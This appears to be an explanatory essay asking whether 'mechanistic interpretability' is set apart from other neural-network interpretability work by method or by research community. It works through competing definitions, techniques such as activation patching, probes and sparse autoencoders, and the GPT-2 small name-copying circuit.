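# Is the distinction between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability methodological, social or both?

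## What interpretability research is, and four meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability research tries to explain what machine-learning models have learned and why they produce their outputs. Most of it now concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers design the procedure that sets those weights, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows, and reading the weights one by one tells them very little. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They added that explanation itself had no formal definition.

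Several overlapping communities do this work. Explainable AI (XAI) is the broad field that produces explanations of AI systems for developers, users and others affected. Natural language processing interpretability (NLPI) is the older academic community that analyses language models, centred on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop. Since 2020, a growing share of the research has been called mechanistic interpretability (MI). Chris Olah coined the term while at OpenAI. People who use it generally mean that they explain a network through its internal workings, but they disagree about whether the term refers to a method, a community, or both.

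The answer is not obvious, because researchers have given similar methods different labels. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They altered individual components inside the models and measured how the models' preference between "he" and "she" changed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) altered components inside the smallest GPT-2 model and measured how its preference between two people's names changed. They presented their technique as a generalisation of the earlier one, but they called their work mechanistic interpretability. Vig and colleagues had called theirs causal mediation analysis and classed it as "structural-behavioral".

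The timing partly explains this, since the new phrase was only just entering print in the spring of 2020, but it does not explain why the confusion lasted. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) quote a 2024 post by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who wrote that he still did not fully understand the difference between the two kinds of interpretability, and that it seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

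### The basic techniques, on one sentence

A language model predicts how a text continues. Wang and colleagues tested the model GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

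Behavioural testing uses only inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. That is good evidence that the model can do the task on sentences like these, but it doesn't show how. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical outputs through very different computations. For example, a model that always repeated the first name it read would complete the Mary sentence correctly. A tester could catch this by reversing the order of the names, but only after thinking of that possibility.

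With feature attribution (also called saliency), a researcher scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, often by calculating how much the output would change if that part changed very slightly. In the example, the first "Mary" and the second "John" might get high scores. The researcher would learn which words mattered, but not the steps the model took to get from them to its answer.

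A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish activations at the second "John" from activations in sentences where no name repeats. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information that a name has occurred before, but the model may not use that information. Vig and colleagues raised this objection to probing, and it was one of their reasons for intervening on the model instead.

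Activation patching is an intervention of that kind. The researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence and on a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, then repeats the first run with the activation of one attention head replaced by its value from the second. The effect of the head is a simple subtraction:

effect = M(original run) − M(run with the replacement)

M is any measure of performance. Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This averaged 3.56 in unaltered runs, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A large drop after the replacement means the head was carrying something needed for the task.

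Vig and colleagues' calculation has nearly the same form. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured how much one neuron or attention head contributed to that change by keeping "nurse" in the input, setting the component to the value it takes when the input has "man", and checking how much the ratio changed.

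A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues looked for one with path patching, a variant that replaces activations only along chosen routes between components. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The account has gaps. When the researchers disabled the Name Mover Heads, backup heads that normally do not take part in the task took over the copying. The researchers also left the MLP blocks largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task once they had disabled every MLP after the first layer.

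The last technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), responds to a difficulty with neurons as units of explanation: a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned set. In symbols, it approximates an activation *h* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features and *z* lists how strongly each is active. The standard training procedure minimises

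‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

so that the SAE pays a penalty for rewriting the activation badly and another for using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. GPT-2 small describes each token with 768 numbers at every layer, and an SAE eight times as wide would offer 6,144 features, nearly all of them inactive on any one token. A researcher might hope to find one that becomes active when a name appears for the second time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applied sparse features to this same task, with an eye to the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Barez and colleagues caution that many features which SAEs extract may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, so a researcher who finds a promising one still has to intervene on it.

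### Four uses of the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow and a broad technical definition of "mechanistic", and a narrow and a broad cultural one.

Under the narrow technical definition, mechanistic research explains a network through its causal mechanisms. A causal mechanism is a regular function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects), and the researcher must find it among the representations between input and output. One example is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because certain attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier "A". A probe with no follow-up intervention does not qualify, since it establishes only a correlation. Barez and colleagues set almost the same two conditions for their survey. Research must engage with a model's internals, and its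 causal claims must rest on interventions.

The broad technical definition drops the causal condition and accepts any research that describes a model's internals. The probe now qualifies, and so does much older NLPI work, such as the 2017 study in which Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues used probes to study what translation models learn about the forms of words. Even thorough behavioural tests still don't qualify, because they don't examine the model's internals.

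In its narrow cultural sense, the word covers any research from the MI community, whatever the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), and as NLPI if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. They cite the paper by Wang and colleagues as an example of the MI community beginning to publish at academic conferences. The paper by Vig and colleagues counts as NLPI, since Belinkov, one of its three joint first authors, is a founder of BlackboxNLP. It is therefore not mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense, though it meets the narrow technical definition. Conversely, Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some of the papers they count as MI satisfy neither technical definition.

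The last meaning, the broad cultural definition, covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. It includes feature attribution, although Olah introduced the term "mechanistic" partly to distinguish his work from feature attribution. It excludes little except research with no explanatory aim, such as a paper that only reports how to train a more accurate model.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in NLPI for years and their paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, so they describe the division mainly from one side, although they discussed the paper with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher. They give examples of the four uses but do not count how often each occurs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes two communities that pursued similar goals and clashed when they met. Barez and colleagues, who now include Saphra, still find that researchers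 use "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks that the MI community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers also differ in how they check explanations, and this can distinguish research communities as much as their techniques can. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation.

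Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users on their real task. If a system is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses using its explanations, and the experimenter compares the results with those they achieve when another person explains. This method provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and a new input and predict the model's output. For GPT-2 small, an experimenter could describe the three steps of the circuit to participants, show them new sentences, and test whether they predict the model's answers better than people who have never heard of the circuit. Human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations are both user studies.

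Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation. Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit this way, testing whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it contains every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and whether it contains any irrelevant components (minimality). The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

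Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or explanation, but they also accepted proxies when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical. User studies can also miss errors, because people can find an explanation clear and convincing even when it does not match what the model computes. Tests of whether a circuit matches the model are designed to detect this mismatch.

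### A test for the distinction

Suppose a reader has to sort a stack of interpretability papers into mechanistic and non-mechanistic, with the authors' names, the venues and every self-description removed, including the authors' names for their methods. The distinction is methodological to the extent that the reader can still sort the papers, social to the extent that the reader needs the removed details, and both if the remaining text and the removed details each add something the other lacks.

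The sorting has to match how researchers actually apply the label. Otherwise anyone could pass the test by making up a rule, such as "mechanistic means causal intervention on internals", and sorting by it without a mistake, which would show only that the rule is clear. The test also assumes that people leave some interpretability work outside the label, so it can't be applied where they follow the broad cultural definition, which includes all of it.

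A reader who sorted such a stack by looking for interventions on a model's components would put the two GPT-2 papers together, and could separate them only by knowing who wrote them or what the writers called their work. If the reader looked instead for a circuit, with a role for each group of heads, the method alone would be enough to separate them.

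## Definitions: whether a rule about methods can separate mechanistic work from the rest

Researchers have proposed several rules for sorting papers by method. These range from accepting any study of what happens inside a network to accepting only an account that runs from input to output without a gap. A rule describes the field well if it includes most of the work that researchers call mechanistic and excludes most of the work that they don't. Each proposal has trouble with at least one of these requirements.

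### Any study of a model's internals

Recent definitions of the field are often as loose as the broad technical one. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as studying a model "by examining its internal computations", which include its activations and the parameters that produce them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe techniques for "succinctly explaining the behavior of neural networks" through their internal representations and computations. Neither definition mentions causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a third definition, in which the organisers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, describe reverse engineering a network's algorithms, "often by examining the weights and activations". The word "often" allows other methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that this loosening was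 unavoidable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts.

Besides behavioural tests, the rule excludes feature attribution, because a saliency map describes the input, even though calculating it uses the network's weights.

A rule about methods admits too much work. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. A year later Giles and colleagues were extracting finite-state automata (simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues count both studies as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although they predate the term by almost thirty years. That is reasonable in a history of the idea, but we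 can't use a rule that admits Elman's study to identify what was new about the work that took the name in 2020, or to explain why the researchers who were probing translation models in 2017 fell outside the label.

### Causal claims about intermediate representations

The narrow technical definition adds that researchers must find causal mechanisms. A small example shows what this involves. Suppose a network receives three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. It may do this with a two-step algorithm:

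*S* = *x* + *y*

output = *S* + *z*

These two lines form a causal model, which is a set of variables and functions that determine some of them from others. Each function is a causal mechanism. In the first, *x* and *y* are the causes and *S* is the effect. The network might instead add *y* and *z* first, then add *x*. Both algorithms would give the same output on every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them.

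An intervention can. Suppose a researcher suspects that one activation, *h*, holds the subtotal *x* + *y*. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (10, 20, 40), which gives 70, and saves the value of *h* from the second run. Then she repeats the first run with the saved value in place of the original one. Each hypothesis about *h* predicts a different output:

| What *h* holds | Predicted output |
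|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + 60 = 61 |
| *y* alone | 1 + 20 + 3 = 24 |
| the whole sum | 70 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

This is activation patching combined with a prediction about the output. Any output other than 6 shows that *h* affects the output, and the predicted output, 33, is also evidence about what *h* does.

One match could be luck, so the researcher has to repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. If *a* is the input of the run she alters and *b* is the input that supplies the replacement, the hypothesis requires that

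network(*a*, with *h* taken from *b*) = (*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₃

for every pair. A real network would rarely pass on all of them, and she would then have to report the share on which it does. To the extent that the equation holds, the two-line algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It is a simpler causal model, and interventions on it correctly predict the results of the matching interventions on the detailed one.

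The detailed causal model, which consists of every activation and every multiplication, is available to anyone who has the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a full record of the calculation on one input the "straightforward explanation". This record formally proves that the input gives the output, but it is neither short nor illuminating, so some simplification is necessary. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that people usually shorten an explanation by naming only the cause closest to the event. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a neural network, so they need not stop at the closest cause and can shorten the explanation by abstraction instead.

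Barez and colleagues adopt the causal rule for the scope of their survey, although they give a looser definition elsewhere. Under this rule, they count even a probe as mechanistic once researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model. They apply the same reasoning to concept-based methods, which look in a model's activations for concepts that people already have names for. A reader using this rule therefore has to sort papers by what the researchers did with a technique rather than by its name.

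### What an intervention leaves open

Barez and colleagues say that changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism precisely. For example, researchers can push a model towards refusing requests by adding a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space, to its activations. If this works, the direction has a causal effect on refusal, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, in other layers, that nobody has found.

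Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to divide the path from observation to mechanism into steps. The first step is to establish whether the model uses the information in its activations, which a probe can't show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, use a similar test for whether a pattern of activations is a representation. The pattern must carry information that a probe could read. Performance must fall when a researcher removes that information. Finally, a researcher must be able to make the model err in a predictable way by inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could test the third condition by inserting the activations for a repeated name into a sentence without one and checking whether the model behaves as if a name were repeated.

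The next step is to go from knowing that a component matters to knowing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch's brain. When experimenters suddenly silence the region, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to it the bird recovers. The sudden loss also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In language models, the measured effect can instead be too small, because later components partly make up for a disabled attention head, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. How much they make up for it varies from input to input.

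A mechanism includes how its components depend on each other, so even a list of components with known roles is not yet a mechanism. In mice, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts a movement the animal is about to make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in the time available. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no measurement of one side alone could have revealed.

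Hu and colleagues combine a loose definition of the field with a demanding standard for mechanistic claims. Most papers will meet the standard only in part, and they say that a single study may address only some of the steps. The standard is sensible advice about evidence, but it places papers on a scale rather than dividing them into mechanistic and non-mechanistic work.

### A complete path from input to output

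Some researchers favor a strict definition. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Geiger and colleagues (2021, 2024) and Mueller and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "mechanistic" for explanations that give a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs, through its intermediate representations, to its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the field has not widely adopted this rule and that it excludes most early MI work.

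Their example is the induction heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Under the end-to-end rule, a researcher would also have to explain how the model recognises the input as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier token to predicting "B". The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small comes closer to meeting this rule, but it still has a gap because the MLP blocks are largely unexplained.

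The rule is imprecise because completeness depends on how fine the steps have to be. In the adding network, the two-line algorithm is a complete path at the level of subtotals, but it doesn't explain how the weights add *x* to *y*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the same point with an example from biology. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism, while someone else may want to explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. They deny that any single level is uniquely mechanistic. If they are right, two people could honestly apply the end-to-end rule to the same paper and disagree, unless they had first agreed on a level of detail.

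### Four conditions on an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most elaborate definition. They note that a science can be defined by its culture, as whatever its scientists do, but they choose a technical definition. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation is about the network itself, which in a language model returns probabilities for the next token. The product people use is a larger system that also includes a procedure for choosing tokens and perhaps tools or several models. The definition excludes explanations of this larger system, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count reading a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) as one such explanation.

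An *ontic* explanation refers to real things. Their everyday counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step causes the next, but there is no aether. Their machine learning example is a 2023 paper by Varma and colleagues on "circuit efficiency". They suggest that this efficiency is a useful idealisation and may not be an entity in the network.

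Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there is no obvious test for whether a feature inside a network is real. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation keeps predicting the activations at every layer, it would be a miracle for the entities it describes to have no counterpart in the network. This argument supports only explanations that predict activations that well. They name one candidate, a 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues of how a network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and concede that some other MI explanations do worse when checked layer by layer.

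Most exclusions come from the *causal-mechanistic* condition, which requires an explanation to proceed step by step along a continuous causal chain, "without any unexplained gaps". This rules out statistical explanations, such as predicting ice-cream sales from shark attacks, and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. It also rules out appeals to a general law. A mechanistic explanation of why a heated rod gets longer would cite the wider spacing of its more strongly vibrating atoms, not the law that "all metals expand when heated". According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, concept-based work fails this condition. Such a study might show that a model's activations differ between friendly and hostile reviews, but this would be a correlation without a causal chain.

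The last condition is that an explanation be *falsifiable*. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines this in one line as yielding testable predictions. The condition does little to separate MI from its neighbours, since behavioural tests yield testable predictions too. It is useful for separating good explanations from bad ones in any of these fields.

These conditions let Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that researchers tend to conflate. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. If a network computes *x* + *y* + *z* by adding *x* and *y* first, an algorithm that adds *y* and *z* first is perfectly behaviourally faithful but is still the wrong explanation.

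The definition is clear but not purely technical, because one of its four conditions rests on what a group of people happened to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that someone could give a causal-mechanistic explanation of a whole system. They limit the definition to models because, as a "historically contingent fact", the field has settled on methods for explaining models, and for this they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the community. The companion paper also presents the definition as following earlier work that includes the 2022 paper on induction heads, yet the ban on unexplained gaps seems to exclude that paper's main finding, unless one takes the finding to explain only the behaviour of the heads themselves.

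An explanation can also pass the test without being true. The companion paper opens with two research teams who explained the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they were inconsistent with each other.

### Rules about aims and readers

Williams and colleagues characterise MI by two commitments. Its researchers look for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour and do not rely only on correlations between inputs and outputs. They also primarily seek scientific understanding that is useful to researchers and developers, and do not directly address end-users or the public.

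That second commitment separates MI from much of XAI, where an explanation may be meant for a patient or a loan applicant. It doesn't separate MI from NLPI, because NLPI researchers also write for other researchers. Williams and colleagues don't want to separate the two. They say they use the term MI broadly, to include earlier and parallel work on language and vision, and they "happily extend the label" to older XAI work with similar ambitions.

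They also write that MI "aspires" to explain networks through their mechanisms. If aspiring is enough, a probing study that stops at a correlation could qualify as a step towards a mechanism. Williams and colleagues treat probes for detecting lies as part of MI research, but they stress that researchers must still show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Eight cases

The table applies six rules to eight cases. The first column represents both the broad technical definition and the looser of Barez and colleagues' two definitions, and the second represents the narrow technical definition and their stricter one. In the SAE case, a researcher has named a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, without any intervention. An asterisk marks an entry based on the wording of the rule because its proponents did not clearly classify the case.

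| Case | Any study of internals | Causal claim about internals | Complete path from input to output | Four conditions of Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Two commitments of Williams and colleagues | Definition of Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | no | no | no* | no* | no* | no* |
| Behavioural test | no | no | no* | no* | not alone | no* |
| Linear probe | yes | no | no* | no* | depends on aim* | yes |
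| Activation patching | yes | yes | not alone* | not alone* | yes* | yes |
| SAE feature named from its top activations | yes | no* | no* | no* | depends on aim* | yes |
| Induction heads | yes | yes | no | no* | yes | yes* |
| Steering vector | yes | yes | no* | no* | depends on aim* | yes |
| Chain-of-thought reading | no* | no* | no* | no* | no* | no* |

Every proposed rule excludes saliency maps, behavioural tests and chain-of-thought reading, at least when they are used alone. So under all of the rules, research that never looks at a model's internal computations is not mechanistic. This distinction is methodological, and a reader could apply it without knowing who wrote a paper. But it only separates MI from behavioural and attribution methods. Most of the confusion over the word "mechanistic" concerns MI and NLPI, and both communities study internal computations.

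The rules conflict on all five remaining cases. The loose rules admit all five, along with decades of older work. The causal rule does better, but it makes mistakes in both directions. It admits the study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, who did not call their work mechanistic. It also admits many early NLPI studies of single neurons, which Saphra and Wiegreffe note checked their findings with interventions. It rejects the SAE feature that has a label but no intervention, although SAEs are among the best-known tools of the MI community, and Barez and colleagues themselves list them as a mechanistic method in their overview of the field.

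Their survey departs from its own rule elsewhere. They give a full chapter to training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to examples in its training data, but say that it does not meet their two criteria. They give less attention to research on causal abstraction because it needs a different theoretical framework, although they call it "arguably mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current MI research rarely refers to causality. If so, researchers can't be following the causal rule when they apply the label.

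None of the eight cases meets either the end-to-end rule or the four conditions as they stand. An explanation like the modular-arithmetic account might, but a definition that fits only a few explanations of small networks excludes nearly all the work called mechanistic.

### A definition as a goal

Defenders of a strict definition can reply that it describes the field's goal, which can be well ahead of its results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that their definition focuses on the goal of MI, and Williams and colleagues write about what the field aspires to. On this view, the definition is right to exclude induction heads because the explanation of them is unfinished. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also deny that the label is a compliment. They write that concept-based work and chain-of-thought reading may be very useful, but should not be called mechanistic because they are a different kind of work.

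The reply is a good defence of strict definitions. A shared standard would let researchers say exactly how far an explanation falls short, which is hard while "mechanistic" can mean any study of a model's internals. But the reply shifts from what the word means now to what it should mean. That protects the definition from counterexamples in current usage, but it also means the definition isn't evidence of that usage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consistently treat their definition as a prescription, since they also defend its conditions as necessary to the practice of active MI researchers.

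Reading the definition as a goal also makes it more inclusive. Vig and colleagues wanted to know which components inside GPT-2 carry gender bias from the input to the output. Whatever they called their work, that is a causal question about the model's internals, so they shared the goal.

None of the six rules separates the two GPT-2 papers. Both papers study internals and intervene on them, and neither gives a path without gaps. A rule requiring a circuit with a role for each group of heads would separate the papers, but it would also exclude steering vectors and labelled SAE features, which the MI community produces in large numbers.

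## How researchers have divided behavioural, mechanistic and human-centred explanation

Researchers have contrasted mechanistic interpretability with other kinds of explanation, and their contrasts combine into three categories. Behavioural explanations account for a model's outputs in terms of its inputs. Mechanistic explanations account for the outputs in terms of the model's internal workings. Researchers design human-centred explanations for particular people to understand and use. These categories don't fit together neatly because they come from two-way contrasts that different researchers drew for different reasons.

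### Behaviourism and the cognitive revolution

Behaviourism dominated academic psychology in the 1950s. Its followers tried to explain human behaviour through stimuli and responses, without referring to mental states. They had little success with language learning, problem-solving or working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to theories of mental representation and information processing. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks is ready for a similar change.

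Davies and Khakzar class feature attribution and counterfactual explanation as behaviourist. In a counterfactual explanation, the researcher looks for a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a rejected applicant her loan. Both methods suited the classifiers that dominated the field before foundation models, because people mostly wanted to know why a classifier had given a particular answer. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on general data and use for many tasks. Their arrival raised the question of what a model had learned before anyone gave it a task, and Davies and Khakzar call research on that question mechanistic.

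Davies and Khakzar divide mechanistic interpretability (MI) into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. In semantic interpretation, researchers study which properties a model represents and how these contribute to its behaviour, using tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. In algorithmic interpretation, they study what operations the model performs on its representations, using tools such as circuit analysis and activation patching. Davies and Khakzar made this division because MI is usually described as reverse engineering a network like a compiled program, a description that clearly covers circuits but may not cover a probe for a concept the researcher chose in advance.

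The two kinds of research share several weaknesses, which is some reason to group them together. A probe can detect a property only if someone thought to look for it. Davies and Khakzar observed in 2024 that every circuit yet found in a real-world language model had also depended on someone specifying the algorithm beforehand. SAEs don't require anyone to choose properties in advance, but someone has to label the features afterwards, and one study had up to 34 million. Interventions help in both cases, but they can't show which of two explanations is right if both predict the same effects.

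This taxonomy does not separate MI from NLPI. One of Davies and Khakzar's main examples of semantic interpretation is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in an ACL journal in 2021. They removed from a model's activations all the information that a linear probe could use to detect a property, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Davies and Khakzar discuss this alongside SAE research from Anthropic because both concern what a model represents and whether the model uses what it represents.

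The historical analogy is loose. In psychology one school largely displaced another, whereas Davies and Khakzar acknowledge that both kinds of interpretability emerged at about the same time. By 2014 some researchers were drawing saliency maps while others were studying what activated individual neurons. Davies and Khakzar also call the two approaches "complementary rather than competing", because a hospital still needs to know why a model gave a particular output even if researchers have studied its representations in detail.

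### Marr's three levels

Davies and Khakzar take a more precise framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system. The network that adds *x*, *y* and *z* shows how they differ:

| Marr's level | What a researcher describes | The adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | The goal, as a transformation of inputs into outputs | Return the sum of three numbers |
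| Representations and algorithms | How the system represents information, and the steps it takes | Hold the subtotal *x* + *y*, then add *z* |
| Implementation | How a physical or software medium carries this out | The particular weights and activations, and the code that runs them |

Behavioural tests can establish the first level but not the second, since the order of the additions makes no difference to the output.

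Researchers had already applied Marr's levels to machine learning, but mainly to training. For a network that learns to play video games, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) described the goal as choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithm as the learning procedure, and the implementation as the software design. Davies and Khakzar object that this leaves open what the trained network represents and what it does with those representations. Without a way to interpret the network, a researcher could say only that its representations are lists of numbers and that its algorithm is the entire calculation from input to output. Because that description fits every neural network, it doesn't explain how this one works.

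Semantic interpretation is meant to identify the representations at Marr's second level, and algorithmic interpretation is meant to identify the algorithm. Causal abstraction can combine them in a causal model whose nodes are representations and whose links are operations. In the adding network, the subtotal is a node and the two additions are links. Davies and Khakzar noted in 2024 that researchers had demonstrated this approach only on small models or on a single layer of a larger one.

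### Mechanistic interpretability as a research strategy

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook contrast two ways of organising research. They describe XAI as following a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many explanation methods, identify situations where people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. One such method, LIME, approximates a complicated model around a single prediction with a simple linear model to identify which input features mattered most. Kästner and Crook accept that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, but object that many separate answers of this kind don't add up to an understanding of how the system works as a whole.

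Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of things and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

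They call the kind of explanation they want "holistic", and distinguish it from what XAI researchers call "global". A global method describes a model's behaviour across many inputs. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the output changes, on average, as one feature changes. A holistic explanation would describe the functional organisation that produces the behaviour, meaning the trained model's parts and how they work together.

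Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers and grouped the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections of the curve-detecting neurons back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed neurons that detect rough lines, which feed neurons that detect lines and early curves, and those feed the curve detectors.

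The neurons might instead have been responding to a few particular curved objects. To check, Olah and colleagues showed them artificial curves and found that changing the fill or colour did not affect the response. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test because the hand-built network would probably have behaved differently if the explanation had been wrong.

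None of these steps is unique to MI, and Kästner and Crook don't think any has to be. They write that what distinguishes MI from traditional XAI "is not the methods it uses" but how researchers coordinate them, testing and revising their hypotheses as they go. Their account of MI therefore includes representation engineering, a technique for locating high-level concepts in a model's activations, even though its developers present it as an alternative to MI.

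This makes the distinction methodological in a wider sense than a rule about techniques. It would be hard to apply to a single anonymous paper, because a coordinated investigation can extend over several papers, as the work on InceptionV1 did. The distinction is also partly social. Kästner and Crook describe such investigations as collective, with tools, skills and standards that a research community shares and improves. But any group of researchers could cooperate in this way, so the social element is no reason to restrict the label to the people who now use it.

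Kästner and Crook answer six objections, most of them about whether the project can succeed:

- **Complexity.** Nobody could inspect the 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3 one at a time. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters at once and recur throughout a model.
- **Missing concepts.** People may lack the concepts to describe what a model has learned. They reply that scientists often invent new ones.
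- **The comparison with biology.** Nobody fully understands the brain either. They reply that researchers know every weight of a network and can intervene on any part of it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.
- **Decomposition.** A network may not divide into parts with separate functions. They reply that a part can be spread over many neurons, and that only trying will show how far a given network divides.
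- **Cost.** Developers may build models faster than researchers can explain them. They expect findings about one model to transfer to others, and add that a slow requirement could give political institutions time to react.
- **Social context.** Knowledge of a model's internals may not predict its effects in society. They accept that it can't predict all of them, and claim only that it generalises better than separate XAI results.

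These are good reasons to attempt MI, but the evidence that it can explain a whole system is weaker, since their main case covers only the early layers of one image classifier. They also say that MI is much more resource-intensive than XAI and may not be justified when little is at stake. They recommend using XAI methods as tools within MI.

### Explanation for someone

Human-centred researchers start from the person who needs the explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things. He found that explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They are selective, because people rarely expect the complete cause and usually settle for one or two causes. They are also social, because explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

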